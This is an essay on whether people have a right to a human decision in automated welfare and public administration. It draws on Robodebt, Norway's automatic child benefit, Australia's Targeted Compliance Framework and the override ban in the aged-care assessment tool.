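A human decision is no substitute for an explanation. Rubel and colleagues describe Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. Her landlord used CrimSAFE, a program that checks criminal records against conditions the landlord had set. It reported a disqualifying record but gave no details, although Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The building manager made the decision to refuse him, but could not have told Arroyo what her son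 was supposed to have done.

Vredenburgh proposes free experts to help people understand and use explanations, and thinks some of them could be AI systems, particularly where an institution distributes opportunities such as jobs. The case for human experts is stronger where a decision can do serious harm, and Vredenburgh gives the examples of criminal legal aid and welfare caseworkers. An applicant may need someone to argue for her as well as inform her.

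Language models make it easy to produce explanations, including false ones. If a formula sets the six hours and a separate language model writes the letter, the letter may contain good reasons that played no part in the calculation. Vredenburgh warns that false explanations are useless or harmful, because people act on them without success. The authority would need to check that the letter matches the rule the formula applied. Caseworkers can also invent reasons after making a decision, so their letters would be worth checking too.

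### Individual justice

Individual justice does seem to require a human to decide. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes it as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it.

The argument assumes that justice sometimes demands this kind of attention, and that people can give it while software can't. Huq's discussion of individual treatment gives reason to doubt the second assumption. A social worker who expects Mrs Hall to fall again because she is 81 and has fallen twice is generalising too. An authority could also give software detailed facts about one person while its caseworkers rely on rough impressions of what old people need.

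Huq does accept that some evidence about groups is the wrong kind. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees it believes the same. Both are probably right, but if the screen had been red, only the friend would have known.

A fraud investigator could make the same mistake as the owner. If nine in ten claims like Mr Smith's contain undeclared earnings, a model's prediction that his does may be justified, but it is a poor basis for finding that he lied. If an agency punished people on such evidence, Mr Smith would have less reason to be honest, because he would face the same accusation either way. Huq treats this weaker incentive as a loss to the state, which wants to deter fraud, and doubts that it gives the individual grounds for complaint.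 An honest claimant facing an accusation would surely disagree. But he needs the agency to check his own payslips, which software can also do.

Language models weaken Binns's second premise further. Older systems could consider only the facts their forms had boxes for, but a language model can read a whole file and comment on the bad back and the fear of falling. It learned to do so from enormous amounts of earlier text, but social workers also learn from earlier cases. If human judgement still differs in kind, the difference must be in how a person weighs those details, which is hard to show from the decisions alone.

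Binns also sees difficulties with human decisions. Judging each case on its merits can conflict with treating similar people alike. If an authority sends only one file in ten to a social worker, the other nine applicants go without individual justice.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) makes a more modest claim than Binns does. It would let people contest a data-driven rule that an authority applies to everyone alike, without requiring the authority to abandon the rule. Mrs Hall would have to be able to argue that she is an exception, and a person or system would have to be able to agree with her.

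### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) raise a worry similar to Weizenbaum's about alien intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They expect the argument that people catch machines' mistakes to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for a reason to keep human judges that would hold even if machines made no mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement, so the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be a defendant next year, and because she knows this, she judges with the thought that she might have been in his place.

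Here a person must decide the verdict. It would not be enough to explain it or to sit with the defendant while a machine reached it. Improving language models would not overcome this argument either, because a court can't send a model to prison, however well it describes the fear of going there.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions the first premise. He argues that exchangeable roles matter because they serve other ends, which AI judges might serve in another way. For example, if the point is to stop judges from being careless or cruel towards people beneath them, it may be enough to design and audit a machine so that it is neither. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need to show that something would still be missing. The best candidate is equality itself, because the defendant would be subject to an authority that could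 never be subject to the same law.

Another difficulty is that many human decision-makers are unlikely ever to be in the position of the people they judge. A social worker may well be 81 one day and unable to get into the bath, so the argument suits home care. But a citizen who sits as an immigration judge will never need to apply for asylum in that country. If the argument rules out machines in asylum cases, it seems to count against the current judges too. It works best for juries and for hardships that can happen to almost anyone.

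### Dignity and mercy

Arguments from dignity often begin with Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Huq mentions a 2006 judgment in which the German Constitutional Court relied on dignity to strike down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. Applied to welfare, the argument is that using a machine to sort and score people treats them as objects.

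That step is uncertain. Dignity has many meanings, and Huq cites a survey that found five in US Supreme Court opinions. He also questions whether human decisions are more dignified. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who gives her ten minutes and takes a dislike to her. People on benefits already face stigma, and some might prefer to deal with a machine. Mrs Hall, for example, may find it easier to tell a machine that she is incontinent.

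Mrs Hall may equally find it degrading. Since people differ, dignity is a better reason for offering a choice than for imposing either method. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists human contact as a right separate from human review, though other legitimate concerns may outweigh it. An authority could respect a choice of human contact by sending a person to her house, even if software later set the hours.

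A talk advertised by OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, distinguished the narrower wish to be judged by an agent who can grasp moral reasons and explain them. Language models make this idea harder to apply because they can state the moral reasons for giving an old woman more help, often better than a tired official can. The authority can't settle the philosophical dispute about whether the models grasp those reasons. People who think that grasping the reasons matters will want a human to decide, unlike those who care only that the right reasons determine the result.

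Huq defines mercy as the use of official discretion to soften a legal consequence that a person would otherwise lawfully face. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that a humane legal system depends on mercy, that judges show it more readily when they could be in the defendant's position, and that it cannot be automated even in principle.

Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so mercy cannot support a right. That doesn't seem to follow. A man who owes the state money may have no right to have the debt cancelled, but he could still have a right to put his case to someone who can cancel it. The claim that mercy is "impossible to automate" is harder to defend. An agency can write a hardship rule, and a language model can recommend a waiver that no rule provides for. If mercy means that a person who could insist on payment chooses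 not to, then software can't show it, but only by definition, and a waiver granted by software would still free the debtor from the debt.

The argument is also limited to sentences, debts and benefit sanctions, where the law permits a harsh outcome. Mrs Hall says she qualifies for help, so she is not asking for mercy. An official who saw granting her care as a kindness would have misunderstood the scheme.

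### Effects on everyone else

Some reasons for keeping people involved have little to do with the person whose case is being decided. One is that people work slowly, so if an official has to examine every debt before sending a notice, the agency can pursue only as many debts as its officials have time to examine. Huq discusses this friction in the case of armed drones, where keeping a human role might prevent a rapid increase in their use. Robodebt, which sent notices without human oversight, shows how such friction could matter in welfare. A language model that examined each debt in seconds would remove the friction, even though it would give good reasons. But friction is only desirable for some activities, and no one would want an official to delay Dutch child benefit to limit how many people receive it.

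Human decisions can also keep the law open to change. A caseworker who meets a situation that the rule-makers didn't foresee may interpret existing wording in a new way. The legal scholars Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI in the courts to shift people's values from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, towards "codified justice", which relies on standard rules. If they are right, later generations might not miss that discretion. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, similarly fears that citizens could lose the ability to deliberate, which they learn by making decisions.

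Huq takes such effects seriously but thinks an individual right to a human decision is the wrong way to address them. Whether a person contests a decision depends on her own circumstances, so individual appeals won't reliably slow down an agency or correct an imbalance of power. A legislature that wants an official to check every debt can require it directly. An official must then decide each case, or at least review the file properly, whether or not the debtor asks.

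### A right to a good machine

Huq finds no ground for a general right to a human decision and proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the authority must not train its system on flawed data, and the system must meet ordinary industry standards. It must also respect privacy, equality and fair procedure, though he leaves the details to later work. Under this right, Catherine Taylor's complaint would be that a badly made system had judged her. The remedy would be to repair the system, which would also protect other people with common names.

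Huq's proposal excludes machines from decisions where there is too little past data or nothing measurable to predict, and from decisions with an ethical element. Deciding how much risk Mrs Hall should live with has an ethical element, so by his account a person would still make a good part of her assessment. He and Binns therefore disagree less about home care than about bail.

However, Huq bases these limits on what machines can do. He was writing in 2020 about predictive models, and he did not expect machines to handle ethical questions in the foreseeable future. Language models now routinely answer such questions. Someone who accepts his reasoning has to judge whether each new model's answers are good enough, whereas Weizenbaum's limit would apply however good the answers became.

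### Which right survives

Of the three forms, the right to contest has the widest support, because the arguments from being heard, from explanation and from being an exception all favour it, provided the reviewer can change the result. These arguments don't establish that the first reviewer must be human, but a person is needed as a last resort, because a language model that misunderstood Mrs Hall once may misunderstand her complaint in the same way.

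The case for letting people opt out is weaker. Opting out suits people who feel degraded by being judged by a machine, but they could get a less accurate decision, and if a human decision takes nine months, only those who can wait will have a real choice. The argument from exchangeable roles supports excluding machines altogether, but mainly from criminal trials and similar exercises of power. Exclusion also denies the machine to people who would have preferred it, such as a defendant who fears a strict judge.

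In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) examines the right in European data protection law against the usual reasons for having it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would instead protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop as well as within it. For home care, this could mean that disabled people help write the formula, applicants can challenge its results, and an official has the duty and the power to withdraw it.

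He argues against a general right to a human in the loop, so his conclusion leaves room for keeping people in charge of particular decisions, such as a criminal verdict. It also draws attention to the stage when the rules are set, which an individual right to a human decision barely affects. Somebody decided that a daughter's visits count against Mrs Hall before she contested her six hours, and a reviewer who must apply the same formula can only check that the deduction was two hours.

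## How discretion passes from caseworkers to the people who write the rules

Caseworkers used to judge how much a relative's visits should reduce each applicant's hours. The formula now deducts two hours from everyone with a visiting relative. One caseworker might have ignored the Sunday visits, while another might have asked what the daughter did there and taken off an hour. Whoever wrote the formula made that judgement once for every applicant, without ever meeting Mrs Hall.

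### Policy at the front desk

Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that frontline officials make policy through their daily choices. In Dedyaev's summary, the welfare a person received depended on how officials shared out their attention, leniency and judgement. Parliament may promise Mrs Hall "necessary" care, but if her caseworker has 80 files and asks each applicant only about washing, the scheme in that district provides only help with washing. Lipsky thought such choices were unavoidable. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) explains that nobody can write instructions for every case, so officials have to interpret vague laws and decide what to do when their instructions conflict.

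Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that computers move discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. Dedyaev points out that a frontline official could relax a rule for one person, but once the rule is in the software, nobody can relax it without redesigning the system.

People still exercise judgement, but they do it before anyone applies, for all applicants at once, and where the person affected can't see it. Mrs Hall may notice and challenge a caseworker's belief that daughters ought to look after their mothers, but if the designer held that belief, Mrs Hall sees only a number.

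### Turning a rule into code

Before a rule-based system can apply a law, somebody has to turn each phrase of it into a condition that a computer can check. Norway's child benefit shows how much choice this involves even when the law is simple. A claimant must be a legal resident who is caring for a child under 18, and only one parent can receive the benefit for each child. Since 1998 software has paid it automatically to many parents of newborn children. Larsson and Haldar (2021) describe the system in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*

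The designers first had to choose the data, and they used the national resident register, which the state keeps for many purposes besides paying benefits. The choice matters because the software can consider only what its sources record. In Britain, the Universal Credit system calculates payments from the wages that employers report. According to Well, Currie and Stewart in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, a claimant whose payslip shows that the employer reported the wrong wages must wait weeks for the right payment.

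They also had to decide which parent to pay. The automatic payment goes to the mother, and couples who want it to go to the father have to apply. The software pays only if the child enters the register within six months of birth, so the parents of a child registered at seven months must fill in a form, though they may be just as entitled to the money.

Finally, the designers had to decide what should happen when the records leave some doubt, for example because the child was born abroad or the father has children from an earlier relationship. They made the software wait for the family to apply, rather than pay first and recover any wrong payments later. This protects the budget, but it makes things harder for foreign workers and for families that differ from the usual pattern. In 2019, 31.5 per cent of the people awarded the benefit had to apply for it. They generally waited longer, and many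 had to apply more than once.

That share had grown since the system began, largely because more foreign workers had come to Norway. The law had hardly changed, and nobody had decided to exclude more families. A caseworker who often met such families might have adapted, but the software kept applying its 1998 assumptions about family life.

Larsson and Haldar argue that a government can't pay a benefit automatically to everyone entitled to it, make almost no wrong payments and leave the law unchanged at the same time. It has to give up one of the three, and it may choose to change the law. In 2016 Norway changed how it calculated some sickness and family benefits, partly to reduce discretion and allow more automation. Making benefits easier to automate can therefore influence who is entitled to what.

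Designers of other kinds of software make similar choices. For a predictive model, engineers choose the data, the type of model and the weight of each factor. Well and colleagues mention a project in New York City's children's services where staff preferred a model that predicted well to one whose results they could understand. A language model can take instructions in ordinary English, but somebody still has to tell it whether family visits count against an applicant.

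In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers can change policy when they translate rules into code. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. A programmer who adds a six-month limit or a two-hour deduction may also be making a new rule, perhaps without realising it, but without those steps. The public would then have no chance to point out cases the rule doesn't fit, such as a daughter with a bad back.

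Citron's argument applies even when the programmer is careful. If the law uses the word "necessary" and the computer needs a number, the programmer has to choose one. But an authority can avoid leaving that choice to a programmer by listing every such decision and having an accountable official approve and publish the list.

### Robodebt

Robodebt shows what can happen when these choices are wrong and software applies them to a whole country. Australia's Department of Human Services devised the scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 after the government adopted it as a budget measure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it aimed to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Commission described the software as a set of business rules that could take only predefined actions on the data it received (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt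 report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, usually a year. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the scheme divided a year's income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the claimant had reported.

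Dan is an invented casual warehouse worker who sometimes claims a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. Dan has 16 busy fortnights in the year, when he earns $1,500 and claims nothing. In the other 10 he earns only $200, so he claims and reports the $200 correctly. He is $50 over the limit, so he loses $25 and receives a benefit of $475.

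Dan's earnings for the year are 16 × $1,500 + 10 × $200 = $26,000. Dividing by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight.

| One quiet fortnight | Using Dan's real earnings | Using the average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $200 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he was entitled to | $475 | $75 |
| Benefit he received | $475 | $475 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over the 10 quiet fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of $4,000, although Dan received what he was entitled to. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the demand to $4,400. Averaging also understates his earnings in each busy fortnight by $500, but this doesn't help him because he wasn't claiming then.

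Many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or become irregular, so averaging was least reliable for the people the scheme was checking. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averages were especially likely to be misleading for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

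Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but with more checks. An extract from the Commission's report, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, describes the change. Compliance officers used to contact the claimant, examine the file and, if necessary, use their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed. The claimant received an income figure for a period that might not match the dates they had worked, and had to provide details to contradict it.

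Dan might therefore have had to find payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from a firm that had closed. The department could have demanded the employer's records, but the scheme left him to find the evidence. If he didn't reply, the department used the average. The designers had decided that missing evidence would count against the claimant, which made the faulty arithmetic much more harmful than it would have been if an officer had checked the result.

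The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. It also quotes the Royal Commission on people who took out loans or emptied their pension savings to pay. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

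Officials had plenty of warning. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about averaging in 2017, though he could hardly believe the department was doing it. Several oversight bodies looked into the scheme, and Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging in numerous decisions. Information Age writes that the method was known to be illegal.

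Those tribunal decisions helped the people who appealed, but the department went on applying the same method to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including a system for bringing important tribunal cases to the attention of senior officials. It also recommends that any new policy proposal include the legal advice on whether the law would have to change first.

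In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'* (Ikonomou, Osborne and Brown) reports that the Commission also found "dishonesty and collusion" behind the scheme. A sealed chapter recommended that the authorities consider civil or criminal action against individuals, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people. Senior people had kept a method that the law didn't allow, so the problem was not simply that programmers had misread a clear instruction. The software let those senior people apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people.

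### When "must" became "may"

While the Royal Commission was still hearing evidence, another Australian system was cancelling benefits unlawfully. This time the law had changed to give officials more discretion, but the software did not allow for it.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who don't carry out tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Repeated failures move a person through a series of warnings into a "Penalty Zone". A third failure there can cost them four weeks of benefit, and they have to apply again to get it back. The process is mostly automated and rule-based, but at this last stage an official considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

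Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if the person had no good excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response in that person's circumstances. Somebody who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

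The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that officials who found no reasonable excuse continued to record the failure on the computer, which still cancelled the payment immediately. An official decided the first question in every case, but no official considered the new one, and the software had no step at which they could have answered it.

Nobody intended to defy Parliament. The employment department's policy staff believed that the amendment only made the law match existing practice, and they assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording, and later said that they had never designed it to support automated decisions. In April 2021 Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically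 important" to discuss the bill. The department replied that it expected no change to the process, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

Routine checks also missed the problem. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone tested those rules against the law. Services Australia had a procedure for finding decisions that the law didn't support, but its staff assumed automatic cancellation was lawful. The fault went unnoticed until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising the department on something else.

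The department then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, although it had draft legal advice by March 2024. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had left job seekers to bear the risk. The 2022 law had also required the department to establish digital protections for job seekers, but more than three years later it had not done so. The department said it had delayed the work after the Robodebt report to fit in with a wider government policy on automated decisions.

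The scale was much smaller than Robodebt's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but on average 16 per cent of the people using the employment service. The automatic final step can't have caused that difference, because the software cancelled the payment of everyone whose failure an official recorded. The difference must have arisen earlier, perhaps from people's circumstances or from the way staff judged their excuses. An official using the new discretion might have noticed the difference and been more lenient, or might have increased it.

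A language model could now consider the second question by reading each file and judging whether cancellation was appropriate. But somebody would have to write instructions about what makes cancellation appropriate, and that person would be making much of the policy that Parliament had left to officials in each case. The Ombudsman's guidance says the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. It advises agencies to get independent legal advice before they automate a discretion.

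### The case for putting discretion into rules

These two failures do not show that discretion is safer with caseworkers. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, private employment services decide whether many compliance failures count against a person, and the Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of those decisions. For people who dealt with a bad service, its discretion was a greater risk than the software.

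Caseworkers' decisions can also depend on things that have nothing to do with the applicant. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied a homelessness service in St. Louis where caseworkers place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer, more stable housing. They inferred the usual rule from past placements and looked for departures from it. Caseworkers departed from it most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and they moved more people into a type of housing when places had recently become free. It is sensible to be more flexible when there are free places. The Monday pattern is harder to defend, although staffing and the timing of applications might explain it.

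Not all frontline staff want more discretion. Huynh (2025) interviewed public servants in Estonia and Denmark for *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*. Those who dealt with cash benefits generally welcomed automation, partly because they thought it fairer to apply the same rules to everyone. Those who arranged social services were more sceptical, because their cases varied more and depended on talking to people. These views match the difference between checking that Mrs Hall is over 67 and deciding what care she needs, though they don't prove whether automation or human judgement is more accurate.

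A written rule is also easier to inspect than the habits of a thousand caseworkers. Schmitz and Bryson argue that software can make an agency more transparent and accountable, because encoding a process sets out its steps and can leave a complete record of decisions. They add that this happens only if the agency designs its systems to keep such records and makes particular people responsible for them. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. An expert who read Robodebt's rules could have worked through a case like Dan's before the department sent any notices.

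A fault in a shared rule is also easier to correct. Once the employment department acted, one decision by its head stopped the cancellations under the amended section, and staff could list the people affected. By December 2025, 604 of them had received a total of $872,963.80. But the department expected people seeking further compensation to find old records to support their claims. The Ombudsman considered this unfair because the department had made the error.

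The ability to correct a rule for everyone is an advantage only if someone with the power to change it is willing to. The tribunal identified the fault in Robodebt many times, but the department kept the rule. Frontline staff can help expose such faults because they see how a rule affects people its writers never met. Schmitz and Bryson count differences in officials' moral outlook as a strength, since some will question an instruction that others follow. The Commission recommended consulting frontline staff when designing new programmes and giving them better ways to report problems. That would be difficult in a system so automated that its staff no longer see individual cases.

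Australia is now returning some discretion to people. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports $44 million of new funding, largely for human decision-makers who will consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. The department also plans to remove automated decisions where the law requires it, according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*. A government can instead pass a law authorising the automation.

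Software does not have to remove discretion. Well and colleagues found that ALLEGRO, which Germany uses to administer a basic unemployment benefit, automates part of the work but leaves caseworkers broad discretion. In Australia, by contrast, the assessor who visits an aged-care applicant may not override the assessment tool's result.

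## When the caseworker may not override: aged-care assessments in Australia

When Australia's Support at Home programme began paying for older people's care in their own homes on 1 November 2025, assessors were barred from changing the funding level that software assigns, even if they think it is wrong. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which puts the applicant in one of eight levels. The levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Adjacent levels differ by between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

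Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel has compared the tool to Robodebt. But a trained person meets or telephones every aged-care applicant, whereas Robodebt sent out notices that no official had checked.

### From the interview to the notice

If Mrs Hall lived in Melbourne, she would first have to wait for an assessor. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

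The assessor's judgement matters a good deal during the visit. She decides how to ask Mrs Hall about bathing, and whether to believe her when she says she manages. She also decides which of 11 clinical questionnaires to use, on matters such as memory, mobility and incontinence.

The software then performs three layers of calculation, according to *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing papers released under freedom of information law. It works out what Mrs Hall can do for herself, then how well her present help meets her needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complicated than those of people with similar abilities and help. The result is a funding level, a place in a separate home support programme, or a refusal. Another algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits for the money.

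The Audit Office calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm", and the published rules set out its first two layers. However, a departmental email describes the third layer as regression equations, and analysts normally estimate the weights in such equations from past cases. The tool is therefore mainly rule-based, but its third layer is closer to a predictive model.

The assessor's screen still has an override function, but the department allows her to use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. She may not move Mrs Hall from level 3 to level 4. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and deal with improper ones when managing their contracts. It made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants, although assessors can use questionnaires designed for these applicants.

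The assessor and Mrs Hall next write a support plan that fits the level. An "assessment delegate" then approves the classification. The delegate holds the legal power to decide, but on the department's reading of the rules, she can approve only the level that the software produced. If the delegate finds an error in the assessment, she can ask for a correction within 42 days. Mrs Hall receives a notice and has 28 days to request a review in writing.

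One person has collected the facts and another has signed the decision, but neither has decided how much help Mrs Hall should get. At a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was. Their answers do affect the level of help. But the designers chose the questions and decided how much each answer counts, so an assessor can describe Mrs Hall's fear of falling accurately and still have no say in how much it counts.

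### The case for removing the override

According to evidence at the same hearing, the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the launch, to remove the override. Liao reports that early departmental guidance had nevertheless promised assessors an override. The department's talking points show that officials telephoned assessment organisations about the new limits on the eve of the launch.

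The department's main reason was consistency, meaning that people with similar needs should receive the same funding wherever they lived and whoever assessed them. This is a serious reason, given how far American asylum judges differ on similar cases. Mrs Hall's neighbour should not get $10,000 a year more than Mrs Hall for the same difficulties because the neighbour has a generous assessor or a son who argues well.

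However, the software makes only the last step consistent. Two assessors might watch Mrs Hall climb the same stairs and record different answers, and the software would give her two different levels. To find out how often this happens, the department could send two assessors to the same applicants and compare the results. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report, says that the department did not verify whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, which is a simpler check.

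Banning overrides may also make inconsistency harder to see. An assessor who is convinced that level 3 is too low could go back and record Mrs Hall as slightly less able than she is. An auditor can examine an override, because the software prompts the assessor to record a reason, but an exaggerated answer looks like any other answer in the file.

Money is another reason to bar overrides. The department says that funding for aged care is limited, and assessors who could override the software would probably raise more awards than they lowered. If the total is fixed, a higher level for Mrs Hall means a longer wait for somebody else. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. It also quotes an MP who said the government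 had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed the underspend on care providers having too little capacity. If he is right, carers' time is scarce even when money isn't, and there is still a good reason to share it out by a common standard, though that doesn't show that this software identifies the people who need it most.

The department also told assessors that they had no legal choice, because the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level. That explains why assessors have to comply, but the government could have written the rules differently.

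### What the trials tested

The department said people should trust the tool because its algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The trial was run to collect data for designing the classification system, so it could not show how well the finished system worked.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry did not review the model, and said its work did not cover whether the system performed well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It said it would be prudent to run a classification system for a period before letting it determine funding. In its opinion on the data, it gave weight to the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision. It also found some gaps. Assessors seldom used the questionnaires on memory and thinking in the first half of the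 trial, until the department reminded them how important these were.

The department later cited another 200,000 assessments, completed in 2024–25, which it had used to improve the algorithm. The government had already decided to remove the override by then, so it can't have based that decision on them. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

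The Hindustan Times article describes a better way to develop such a tool. Researchers would assess a large number of people, establish what care they needed, and then check whether those who received it did well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and the designers relied on those estimates. The article adds that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the software combines them. The errors could also partly cancel out, but nobody knows which happens without a study of the whole tool.

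The programme is meant to help people stay in their homes, so researchers could follow applicants at each level and count how many fell, went to hospital or moved into a nursing home. A quicker test would be to ask every assessor to record the level she would have chosen, without letting her award it. The department could then see where assessors' choices differ from the software's, and ask a panel of clinicians to examine a sample of those cases. This would not delay anyone's care, and the government's consistent standard would stay in place during the test.

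### What the review figures show

About 800 people had asked for a review when the Hindustan Times article appeared, and the number later rose to 989. Those 989 requests came in about seven months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, so people were asking roughly ten times as often. Part of the increase could be due to publicity, or to people not yet understanding the new programme.

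By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. Liao does not say what happened to the other 65.

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent. This figure does not show that the software gives most people the wrong level, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad result and somebody to help them write the letter. Assuming assessors kept up the pace of 2024–25, fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review.

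The table shows two invented countries that each carry out 100,000 assessments. Their review figures are identical, but one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People given the wrong level | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Of those, people who ask for a review | 600 | 600 |
| People with the right level who ask for a review | 400 | 400 |
| Share of reviews that succeed | 60% | 60% |
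| Share of all assessments that are wrong | 2% | 20% |

In Country A, 30 per cent of people given the wrong level of help ask for a review, and in Country B only 3 per cent do. Australia could resemble either country. People who receive too much help have no reason to complain, so reviews provide almost no information about that kind of error.

Even the outcome of a single review is hard to interpret. A changed decision may mean that the assessor entered a wrong answer or that the applicant's health has since got worse, neither of which is a fault in the formula. An affirmed decision may mean only that the software applied the rules correctly. If reviewers are bound by the same criteria as delegates, as the department's reading of the rules implies, they can't correct a formula that undervalues memory loss.

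Individual complaints can still reveal particular faults. Scarr's *Senate Speech* describes a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more support and was reassessed as needing less. The disease can disable people very quickly, and on 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people who have it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers benefit from higher funding, so somebody independent should check them, but even 150 confirmed errors would not give an error rate.

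### Attempts to restore the override

In March 2026 Rae said that the tool was "doing a good job". The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock co-sponsored a bill to restore the override, which the Senate passed on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party opposed the bill, according to Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026).

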